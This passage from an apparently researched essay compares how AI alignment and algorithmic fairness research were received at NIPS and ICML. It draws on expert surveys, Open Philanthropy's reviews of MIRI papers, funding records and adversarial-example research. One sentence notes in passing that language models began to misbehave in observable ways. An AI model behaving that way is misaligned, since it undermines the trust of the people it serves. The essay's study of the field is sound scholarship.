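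In the paper's table, 47% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority and 11% wanted a lower one. This result looks more favourable, but the question defined such research very broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing potential risks instead of improving capabilities. Its examples included making models easier to interpret, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification), policy research and work on long-term existential risks. A respondent could want more of all this without wanting NIPS to publish more papers on reward learning. Many could also reasonably have counted fairness research as AI safety research.

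### Why "important" did not mean "worth working on now"

One likely reason for the gap is that respondents thought the danger was far off. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Someone who expects a problem to arrive in the 2060s can reasonably believe that researchers will understand it better once they know what those machines look like.

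Answers to an open survey question support this reading. Seventy-four respondents described what they considered the most important misunderstandings behind public concern about AI, and AI Impacts sorted their replies into overlapping categories. Thirteen said that people underestimated how far away human-level AI was at the current rate of progress, ten that people overestimated the state of the art, and seven that fiction had influenced people too much. Only two said that people overestimated the distance to human-level AI. Because respondents were asked to list mistakes made by worried people, their answers could not give a balanced picture, but they do show which objections came to mind.

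The difficulty of alignment is a less convincing explanation. A third of respondents thought the problem was harder than others in AI, but a quarter thought it was easier. Some may have expected ordinary progress in AI to solve it.

The wording also matters, because the importance question was about the problem alone, while the value question compared it with everything else in AI. Machine learning researchers choose their subjects partly because they find them valuable, so many would probably have rated any unfamiliar subject below their own. The survey included no equivalent questions about fairness, so we cannot tell whether respondents were unusually cool towards alignment or would have answered similarly about discrimination.

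If NIPS had sent a paper about Russell's problem to five respondents chosen at random, however, there would have been an 83% chance that at least one thought the problem unimportant or unreal, and a 73% chance that most thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI. These views could have led to a borderline paper being rejected. But NIPS's matching software took reviewers' interests into account, so the real reviewers were not chosen at random. A reviewer can also accept a good paper on a subject they would not work on themselves.

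None of the 16 published reviews of the main alignment papers at NIPS called the problem unimportant. If 30% of reviewers thought it was, they would have written about five of those reviews. Sceptics may have been less likely to receive these papers, or may have kept their doubts to themselves.

The sample was probably not badly skewed towards people who already worried about AI, because the invitation did not mention the survey's content and respondents and non-respondents had fairly similar backgrounds. But respondents had spent less time in the field on average, 8.6 years compared with 11.1 for non-respondents, and had fewer citations. Senior researchers, who had more influence as area chairs and programme chairs, may have held different views.

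### Leading researchers who dismissed the risk in public

Several well-known researchers told the public that worrying about advanced AI was premature. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, told a technology conference that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The news site The Register reported the remark, and people repeated it for years. The comparison allows that the problem could be harmful but implies that nobody can do useful work on it yet, which is close to what most respondents said about Russell's problem a year later.

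In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, published *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity* in *MIT Technology Review*. He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a senior group, when they expected AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni had not asked whether such AI would be dangerous, as Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in a reply in the same magazine. They argued that someone can expect superintelligence to be decades away and still worry about it.

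The same month, a panel of academics and industry researchers convened by Stanford University published the first report of the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. The panel found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and advised policymakers to concentrate on more immediate questions such as fairness, privacy and employment.

Some critics set the two fields against each other. Kate Crawford, who gave the invited talk on bias at NIPS in 2017, argued in the *New York Times* in June 2016 that alarm about superintelligence was a distraction from the discrimination that AI systems were already causing. She and the legal scholar Ryan Calo made a similar case in *Nature* that October. Anyone persuaded by this argument would have thought that alignment research was premature and also took attention away from people who needed help now.

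Safety researchers had noticed the hostility. Müller and Bostrom wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that some people ignored the risks of superintelligent AI or considered them science fiction. Russell and Dewey objected in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that critics had called their agenda "anti-AI". *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), whose subtitle refers to a "battle" over whether the discussion was legitimate, called for reasoned debate instead of Hollywood fantasy and uninformed speculation.

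These statements show what prominent people were willing to say, but they are a poor guide to what the average reviewer thought. Only 11% of the survey's respondents thought the problem Russell described was not a real one. Public dismissals could still have mattered if they changed what researchers thought their peers believed. A doctoral student who had heard Ng's remark might have expected reviewers to dismiss an alignment paper and chosen another topic, even if most reviewers would have read it fairly.

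### How attitudes changed after 2016

The next large survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), covered bias as well as alignment. In September and October 2019, 524 of the 3,030 people invited (17%) replied. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and the rest had taken part in the 2016 survey.

Respondents rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues carefully over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Most issues scored about 2.5. "Value alignment" ranked below bias in criminal justice, which was among the top five, but above hiring bias, which scored about 0.3 points lower than most of the other issues.

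Researchers were more concerned about criminal sentencing than hiring, although disparate impact law is strongest in hiring and hardly reaches sentencing. This fits poorly with the idea that law made fairness matter to them. ProPublica's investigation may have influenced them more than the four-fifths rule did, though they may also have thought that losing one's freedom is worse than losing a job offer. The alignment item was vague, since making systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" would cover a good deal of fairness research.

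In the same survey, 68% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, up from 47% in 2016. However, Zhang and colleagues had changed the definition, and their examples included making systems robust to unusual or deliberately misleading inputs, which was already a popular subject. The new wording could have caused some of the increase, but probably not all of it, because AI Impacts returned to the 2016 definition three years later and got almost the same result, 69%.

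AI Impacts also repeated the questions about Russell's argument. The figures below come from its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which had 738 respondents, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which had 2,778.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument points at an important problem | 70% | 82% | 86% |
| At least as valuable to work on now as other problems in AI | 36% | 60% | 70% |
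| Harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Society should give safety research a higher priority | 47% | 69% | 70% |

The share of researchers who thought alignment was worth working on grew much faster than the share who thought it was important, and the gap between the two fell from 34 percentage points to 16. Since most researchers already believed in the problem in 2016, this suggests that disbelief was not the main obstacle then.

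It is less clear what changed their minds. The share who called the problem harder than others rose sharply, so they had not come to think it easier. They also did not expect human-level AI much sooner, at least at first. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of it moved only from 2061 to 2059, while the share who thought alignment at least as valuable as other work rose by 24 points. In 2023 the forecast jumped to 2047, but that share rose by only another ten points. Alignment may have gained present-day examples of its own as language models began to misbehave in ways that researchers could see and study, and this may have changed some minds. The surveys had no question about this. The 2023 survey also invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the later change may reflect a different mix of people.

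In a small experiment within the 2023 survey, some respondents saw the old definition of AI safety research, and others saw one that added work on measuring and reducing bias. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports no significant difference in how much the two groups wanted to prioritize this research (p = 0.56, with 1,329 respondents). If researchers had thought bias deserved much more priority than the other examples, mentioning it should have raised support. But bias was one of five examples, and some respondents may have been thinking of it already.

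In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the AI Impacts survey left out the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. That is a fair objection to treating the results as the opinion of the whole field, but it matters less for understanding reviewers at NIPS and ICML. Mitchell also suspected that people keen to be heard would be more likely to reply. In the survey's defence, AI Impacts notes in its *FAQ* that 2023 respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else.

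A different kind of question produces a very different impression. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Among the 3,718 who answered, the commonest replies concerned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Bias came up in 4.5% of answers, and alignment and control in 4.0%. A further 3.4% mentioned existential risk, according to the full table in Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

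O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention it receives in the media and in policy. But a low share of first choices does not mean that researchers dismiss a problem. Fewer than 5% chose bias first, and it would be wrong to conclude that the rest were unconcerned about it. The response rate was also low. The reported 7.6% counts everyone who began the survey, but the answers analysed came from only about 4% of the people invited.

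Comparing bias with alignment is more useful because both figures come from the same people answering the same question. Fairness papers far outnumbered alignment papers in 2017 and 2018, but by 2024 researchers named bias and alignment as concerns at about the same rate.

More recent work suggests that AI practitioners have become gloomier about AI. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (November 2026), 33% of practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of experts in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. The two surveys sampled different groups, so some of the difference may not be a change of opinion. In both, one of the most pressing concerns was inaccurate information, a harm people can already see.

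## Did it matter who did the work and who paid for it?

In 2016 people outside universities did much of the writing on alignment, and they explained their ideas on blogs more often than in refereed papers. Most academics who read some of this work were unimpressed, and one of the field's main funders thought the field's best-known organisation had put other researchers off. But the alignment papers that NIPS accepted, like the fairness papers, came from leading labs and professors, and both fields had sponsors. Alignment's reputation may have kept some people from working on it. Sponsorship probably affected how many papers each field produced, but it is a poor explanation of how reviewers judged them.

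### What outside experts thought of MIRI's research

The best-documented case of academics judging agent foundations research is a review by the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2016, while it was deciding how much to give MIRI, MIRI sent it five recent papers or results. Four were written papers, and each was examined by two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, who were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reports from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result was still unpublished, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

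Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty. Nobody has had enough computing time to calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, so it seems reasonable to give a 1 in 10 chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the definition of π already determines the digit. MIRI wanted rules for assigning sensible probabilities in such cases. *Inductive Coherence* gives an algorithm that respects logical relations, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements never sum to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gives one that learns from patterns, such as how often each digit has come up so far.

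In Open Philanthropy's summary, its advisers and the outside reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one clear exception. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five items together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They thought a supervised student would do substantially better.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives the reasons for this verdict. One outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* pointed out that its algorithm takes double-exponential time, which makes it useless to anyone who has to decide soon, and doubted that the paper aimed for the right properties. This reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and thought the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities".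 The other reviewer wanted a natural example in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not.

*Asymptotic Convergence* fared worse. One reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem, though they could probably be fixed. The same reviewer thought it almost self-defeating for a paper about limited computing power to assume an unlimited amount. The other reviewer wrote that any competent, mathematically mature graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two".

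The exception was *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which had already appeared at a 2015 conference on theorem proving. It concerns a program that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Gödel's theorems imply that a consistent logical system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot fully verify a successor that reasons in the same way. Fallenstein and Kumar get around this by assuming that certain very large sets exist. A system that assumes n + 1 of these sets can trust whatever a system that assumes n of them proves, so a program that starts with enough of them can approve a long chain of successors, each assuming one fewer set. The paper implements this in working software.

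The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the paper exceptionally well written. One of the advisers thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was still "really unexcited about this as safety research" because they expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb instead of proofs.

The paper more likely did well because Kumar belonged to the theorem-proving community than because it hardly mentioned AI. One adviser noted that *Inductive Coherence* did not mention safety either, and its outside reviewers were lukewarm. Kumar had helped build the earlier software that the paper extends, and specialists in that area already knew how to value this kind of result.

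### How MIRI replied

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016), MIRI's executive director, conceded many of the technical points. He agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in the fact that the simplest way of respecting logic and the simplest way of learning from patterns did not seem to combine. Attempts to reconcile them had led to the fifth result, a theory called logical induction. A reviewer who had only one of the two papers was unlikely to see this.

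Soares also defended MIRI's choice of subjects. MIRI looked for questions that were not "a natural fit" for established subfields of computer science, since academics were likely to work on the others. He argued that some deep problems might be badly suited to the usual methods rather than especially hard.

Before the reviews began, he estimated how outside reviewers would respond to each paper. The fourth paper in the table, *Optimal Predictors*, was an unfinished draft on a related problem.

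| Paper | Good | "Meh" | Bad | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Sound, but not exciting |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Small advance, gaps in the proofs |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressive |

He based these estimates partly on reviews MIRI had received from IJCAI, the general AI conference. He expected most reviewers to find the mathematics correct, but to be unsure whether it was difficult, what problem it was meant to solve and what use it had. *Inductive Coherence* received roughly that response. He was too pessimistic about the theorem-proving paper and too optimistic about errors, since he had written that serious technical flaws would surprise him. He admitted that the criticised proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published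 clarifications.

Predicting lukewarm reviews does not show that the work deserved better ones, because someone doing weak research could make the same prediction. If lukewarm reviews were equally likely whether or not MIRI had made progress, they are not evidence either way. The theorem-proving paper suggests they were not equally likely, since its subject was just as strange and the outside reviewer still recognised its quality.

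Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, offered a more radical defence in comments that Soares reproduces. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to be so simple at their core that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He took complicated proofs as a sign that researchers were still confused. This may be true of some discoveries, but it doesn't help a reviewer tell a simple deep idea from a simple shallow one. Conferences handle that problem by asking for theorems and experiments, which puts the kind of work Yudkowsky valued most at a disadvantage.

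MIRI also objected to the selection. Rob Bensinger, who worked on its communications, pointed out that Open Philanthropy had left out the only paper MIRI sent that was written for academic publication. That paper, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, appeared at UAI, and Soares had given it a better than 40% chance of a good reception. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection weighted towards newer staff, and wanted to avoid conflicts of interest over work done with Christiano. The UAI paper may have been excluded because it built on an earlier one that Christiano had co-written. Including it would probably have improved the average.

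### How close was this to a conference review?

The outside reviewers filled in a form with sections on novelty, technical quality, significance and clarity, almost the same criteria that NIPS used. Open Philanthropy asked them whether the results improved our understanding of reasoning with limited computation, and left AI risk to its advisers. The reviewers' reports are therefore the best available guide to how a conference might have received agent foundations papers. On this evidence, *Asymptotic Convergence* could have been rejected for ordinary reasons.

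Open Philanthropy's overall verdict was much less like a conference decision because it depended heavily on whether the research would make advanced AI safer, which NIPS did not ask its reviewers to judge. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to AI safety, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy's reviewers also knew whose papers they were reading and did not have to choose between those papers and thousands of others.

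The advisers' doubts came from a disagreement with MIRI about which kind of alignment research was worth doing, not from hostility towards alignment. All four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Christiano and Amodei also co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which NIPS accepted the following year. Christiano had thought about these problems the longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI's approach, so some of the scepticism may have come from unfamiliarity.

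Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. MIRI (2016) called the grant the largest it had ever received. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*), largely because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) repeats the favourable assessment. The reviewer was already interested in AI safety, so the episode reveals little about typical NIPS reviewers, but it does show that MIRI could win over a respected specialist once it had a single, finished result to present.

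### Arguments on blogs

The 2016 reviews also show that anyone who wanted to follow the argument for the research had to know which websites to read, because researchers published their proofs and their reasons separately. Open Philanthropy's form referred outside reviewers to posts on MIRI's website for an explanation of why the results mattered. The adviser who noticed that *Inductive Coherence* did not mention safety read the accompanying post and found that it barely addressed the question either. Another adviser explained some of their doubts about the theorem-proving paper by agreeing with a post on Christiano's personal blog.

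Soares thought MIRI's choice of problems would be hard to justify wherever the arguments appeared, because it depended on what he called "inchoate mathematical intuitions", which were very hard to pass on. He planned more blog posts to explain these intuitions, and he hoped MIRI's choices would become easier to judge once it had a record of solving problems or failing to.

A NIPS reviewer had only an anonymous paper of about eight pages to judge. Authors could not easily link to their own blog for the motivation, because that would have revealed who they were, so any case for the problem had to fit in the paper. This was harder for alignment than for fairness, since most readers already knew why racial discrimination was bad and few had thought about how a machine might misinterpret its instructions. The reviewer who asked for better motivation in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*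 was responding to this kind of missing explanation.

Blogs were respectable enough that one of the outside reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* recommended a post on theoretical computer science to its authors. Fairness researchers used blogs too, but mainly to advertise refereed work. In October 2016 Google's research blog published *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* (Hardt, 2016), a post about equal opportunity, the weaker of the two criteria in the equalized odds paper. The post explains the paper's loan example in plain language and links to an interactive demonstration built by another Google team. NIPS had already accepted the paper, so the post could not influence its reviews.

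An alignment researcher who published only on a forum got quick comments from people with the same background, which can be more useful than three anonymous reviews. But most machine learning researchers never saw the work, and those who did had no sign that anyone outside the alignment community had checked it. A doctoral student also could not count the post as a conference paper.

### Did researchers avoid alignment because of MIRI?

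In explaining its 2016 grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI communicated in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It thought this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It also mentioned unprofessional behaviour by some staff, and worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and almost no hands-on experience of machine learning.

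Open Philanthropy was in a good position to know, because its staff had talked to MIRI for years and its advisers worked among mainstream researchers. It had no obvious motive to exaggerate, since it was explaining why it had given MIRI money, and MIRI's staff read the page before it went online. But it gave no examples and named no one who had stayed away, so its claim is a well-informed impression.

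The closest thing to independent testimony, however, comes from an outside reviewer whose low opinion of MIRI's papers did not extend to their subject. The professor saw no computer science sensibilities in the papers, but was "quite enthusiastic about the general space" MIRI was working in and praised the academics who advised it. This is only one person, and someone who had agreed to review the papers may have been more open-minded than most.

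If there was a stigma, anonymous review would have reduced its effect, though reviewers could still see a paper's vocabulary and references. In 2016, NIPS accepted "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning," by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues, although it cited *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines that outthink people. Reviewers later objected to the terms "strong AI" and "AI safety," which an author could change.

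A researcher choosing a field has no such protection, because colleagues, supervisors and hiring committees know what each person works on. A student who expects them not to take alignment seriously has good reason to pick something else. Fear of association therefore more plausibly explains a shortage of alignment papers than harsh reviews of them. Nobody has measured how large this effect was.

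The stigma also had limits, because prominent academics associated themselves with the subject. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, made alignment a central part of his research. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thanked Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, in the acknowledgements of *Inverse Reward Design*. They evidently did not expect these names to harm them after publication.

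### Who wrote the accepted papers?

Some of the most prestigious employers in machine learning supported fairness research. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* was written by Moritz Hardt at Google, Eric Price at the University of Texas at Austin and Nathan Srebro at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Alekh Agarwal and several of his co-authors on *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* worked at Microsoft Research, as did Kate Crawford, who gave the 2017 invited talk on bias. Many of these people were known for other work. When a theorist with a reputation in optimisation starts to write about fairness, they bring students, colleagues and experience of what reviewers like.

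Alignment research also came from well-known people and labs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* came from OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the best-known AI labs. The Berkeley papers' authors included Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, a leading robotics researcher. Satinder Singh, a senior figure in reinforcement learning, co-wrote *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the borderline case from 2017.

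The two groups of institutions also overlapped. According to a footnote in the equalized odds paper, Price did part of the work while at OpenAI, a lab founded less than a year earlier to make advanced AI safe and beneficial. If reviewers had been biased for or against work connected with OpenAI, the bias would have affected both fields.

Google's name also probably did not help the equalized odds paper through review. The full version did not go online until October 2016, after NIPS had made its decisions, so reviewers could not have seen the authors' names there while judging the paper. They might have heard in a talk who wrote it, or guessed, but the same was true of the Berkeley work.

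Fairness researchers had some influence over the conferences. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, one of Agarwal's co-authors, was a programme chair of NeurIPS 2018. Programme chairs choose area chairs and set policy, so a sympathetic one could in principle help a field. There is little sign of this in the figures, since fairness's share of the main track barely changed between 2017 and 2018.

### One funder on both sides

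The two fairness papers that ICML honoured in 2018 show that a sponsor's identity reveals little about a field. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) came from a Berkeley group. Its acknowledgements list a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research, and no company. The group also thanks the students of a Berkeley course on fairness in machine learning, who had discussed an early version of the work. A course like that supplies a field with people who know its problems, and does so faster than a grant to one laboratory can.

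The other was *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), by Tatsunori Hashimoto, Percy Liang and two colleagues at Stanford. Open Philanthropy paid for it.

The paper studies a company that keeps retraining a model on data from its own users. If the model serves the majority best, minority users are less satisfied and more of them leave, so the next batch of data contains fewer of them and the model serves them even worse. The authors' method does not need to know who belongs to which group. It assumes only that every group makes up at least a certain share of the users, and it protects against the worst case that this allows. In practice, training minimises the average of

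max(loss − η, 0)²,

where η is a threshold. The model ignores people it already serves well, and pays much more attention to those it serves very badly.

Hashimoto and his colleagues tested this on autocomplete software for tweets. They used ratings from 1,000 online workers to simulate how users would respond over time. For tweets in African-American English, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of people who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction fell only slightly for Standard American English. The researchers warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

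A year earlier, in May 2017, Open Philanthropy had awarded Liang's group $1,337,600 over four years. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI and describes its purpose as research on AI safety and alignment. The paper's acknowledgement does not specify which award supported the work, but this is the most likely one. If so, a grant intended to establish AI safety as a field helped fund one of the period's most celebrated fairness papers.

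A model that performs reliably for people who are rare in its training data is useful both to someone worried about discrimination and to someone worried about systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Hashimoto and his colleagues presented their result as fairness and argued for it using the philosophy of John Rawls, who held that a society's justice should be judged by how it treats its worst-off members. They could have presented much of the same mathematics as robustness. The label probably mattered more to reviewers than the source of the money, which they would not normally have known because authors leave acknowledgements out of anonymous submissions.

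### How much could money explain?

By 2017 alignment was well funded for such a small field. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute distributed about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, among 37 research projects, including Kumar's follow-up to the theorem-proving paper. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and $30 million to OpenAI in March 2017. There is no comparable total for fairness. Google and Microsoft paid their fairness researchers salaries, which do not appear in lists of grants.

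More money for alignment would not necessarily have meant more conference papers, because part of it went to people who were not trying to publish at either conference. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI was $1.25 million a year, nearly four times what Liang's group received annually. Liang's group wrote for conferences like ICML, but MIRI's main programme hardly appeared at either conference. Open Philanthropy accepted this, and one reason it gave for supporting MIRI was that traditional funders were less likely to.

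Grants also take time to produce papers. Open Philanthropy said the Stanford grant was meant to train younger researchers, make technical progress and establish AI safety as a field. The grant began in July 2017 and supported Liang and three graduate students. Such a grant could add a few papers by 2018 and many more afterwards, but fairness was already ahead by the end of 2017. Open Philanthropy deliberately looked for "top AI researchers", which suggests it thought alignment still lacked academic standing.

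Both fields could get ordinary public funding. NSF money supported *Delayed Impact*, *Inverse Reward Design* and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Berkeley's alignment researchers also had grants from the US Air Force and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, so conventional funders evidently considered their projects on rewards and robots respectable enough to support. Agent foundations research depended much more on private donors who already cared about AI risk.

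Sponsorship could therefore partly explain why there were more fairness papers, if companies and universities employed more people to work on fairness. It explains a difference in acceptance rates much less well, because reviewers usually could not see who had paid for a paper, and when the funding became public, the same funders appeared in both fields.

Almost everyone who got an alignment paper into NIPS or ICML worked at a famous institution or with a famous professor. That might only reflect who was doing reward learning in those years, but the programme would look the same if reviewers had accepted work on an unfamiliar problem only when it had the polish of an experienced group. To tell which explanation is right, someone would need to find the alignment papers that less experienced authors submitted and compare their acceptance rate with that of fairness papers by similar authors.

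## What do other kinds of research show about these explanations?

Fairness research in 2016–2018 had usable definitions, public data, real victims, a body of law and respected employers together, so comparing it only with alignment research cannot separate the effects of these advantages. Three other bodies of work had a different mix of them. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, had a clear measure of success but little documented harm, and it flourished at the main conferences. Legal and sociological critics of unfair algorithms wrote about the same harms as the fairness theorists but published mostly outside those conferences. Alignment research gained datasets and measurable failures after 2018 and later won awards. All three cases suggest that the form of the research mattered, though so much changed for alignment at once that its later success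 is hard to interpret.

### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a neural network label it wrongly. ICLR published the paper the following year. Most later papers on defences used the same rules. The attacker gets a random image x with the correct label y, and looks for a change δ that will

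maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here L is the model's loss, which is high when its answer is badly wrong, and ε limits the size of the change. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a common rule let the attacker change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A defence scored well if the model still labelled most of the test images correctly.

This gave researchers a number to improve on data that anyone could download, as equalized odds and the Adult dataset had done for fairness. In their slides for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) counted 13 papers on defences at ICLR 2018. Defences alone therefore made up nearly 4% of the roughly 340 papers ICLR accepted. Fairness made up 1.6% of the NeurIPS main track that year, although the comparison is uneven because ICLR focuses on neural networks.

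Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, completely breaking six and partly breaking another. An attacker usually finds δ by following the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. Many defences made the gradient useless, for instance by adding a random step or one that has no gradient, but left the model's errors in place. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the randomness and replaced the steps that had no gradient with smooth approximations. ICML's two best paper awards in 2018 went to their paper and *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*.

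NIPS also hosted contests on adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2017 contest, which Google Brain organised to speed up research. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) proposed the next one as a way to make "measurable progress". By November 2019, a reading list that Carlini (2018) kept updating linked to more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. His full list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. These lists include papers that no conference accepted, so they measure how many people took up the subject, not how reviewers judged it.

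### A popular problem with few victims

Many of these papers presented small changes to images as a security threat. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system that an attacker could fool only with an undetectable change, and could not find a convincing one. The most common example was a subtly altered stop sign that makes self-driving cars crash. But an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and a safe car has to handle missing signs anyway.

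Real attackers existed, but they did not follow the rules researchers had set. Spammers write their own messages, so they have no reason to make tiny changes to a randomly chosen one. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture noticeably, because viewers who want to see the fight will not complain.

Some defences could make a system easier to attack, because they increased its errors on ordinary images. Suppose an undefended model gets 5% of ordinary images wrong and a defended one gets 13% wrong. An attacker who submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong will need about 20 attempts on average against the undefended model, but only about eight against the defended one.

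Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading MNIST defence, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. They let the attacker repaint the background as long as the digit stayed readable, and the defence failed on every image. Drawing random lines across the image also defeated it, after a median of six attempts.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, had helped establish the rules. He and his earlier collaborators meant them as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to more realistic problems. The 2018 paper concluded that they had not, and cited the number of papers on the toy problem as a sign of how much quantifiable rules help follow-up research. Goodfellow disagreed on some points. He thought that work on small changes could still be useful basic research, and that designers should weigh errors on ordinary inputs against errors under attack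 according to how often they expected attackers. On one set of results, a defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Adversarial examples became a standard subject without a ProPublica investigation or anything like the four-fifths rule. This weakens the idea that a field needed present harms and existing law to succeed with reviewers. It supports the idea that a clear score and shared data could be enough to attract many papers, including some whose practical purpose was doubtful.

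The case is only weak evidence against speculative framing as an explanation. Reviewers evidently accepted papers about attacks that nobody had carried out, but the classifiers existed, and a sceptical reviewer could make one fail on an ordinary computer. Alignment researchers who wrote about highly capable agents asked readers to imagine the system itself.

Sponsorship may also help explain why adversarial examples attracted so many papers. Google Brain employed several of the leading researchers and ran a contest, and Goodfellow was already famous for his work on generating images. With the same rules but less prestigious authors, the subject might have attracted fewer papers. It also appealed to people who had no interest in security, because it revealed something surprising about how neural networks classify images.

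### Fairness research without theorems

Critics from law, philosophy and the social sciences also wrote about unfair algorithms, often about COMPAS. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveyed 58 such critiques of technical fairness research from 2015 to 2021. The critiques discussed the same harms and legal background that might explain why fairness research succeeded at NIPS, but most contained no algorithm or theorem.

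Ben Green argued that COMPAS was biased towards imprisonment regardless of its error rates. Researchers had measured reoffending in a form that machine learning could use, but had not done so for many alternatives to prison, so a COMPAS score gave judges a precise number for only one consideration. Rodrigo Ochigame and colleagues objected that defining fairness as a mathematical property of an algorithm left out larger reforms, such as ending cash bail and mandatory minimum sentences. They wanted people to judge whether decisions were fair in a particular social setting, rather than whether algorithms were fair.

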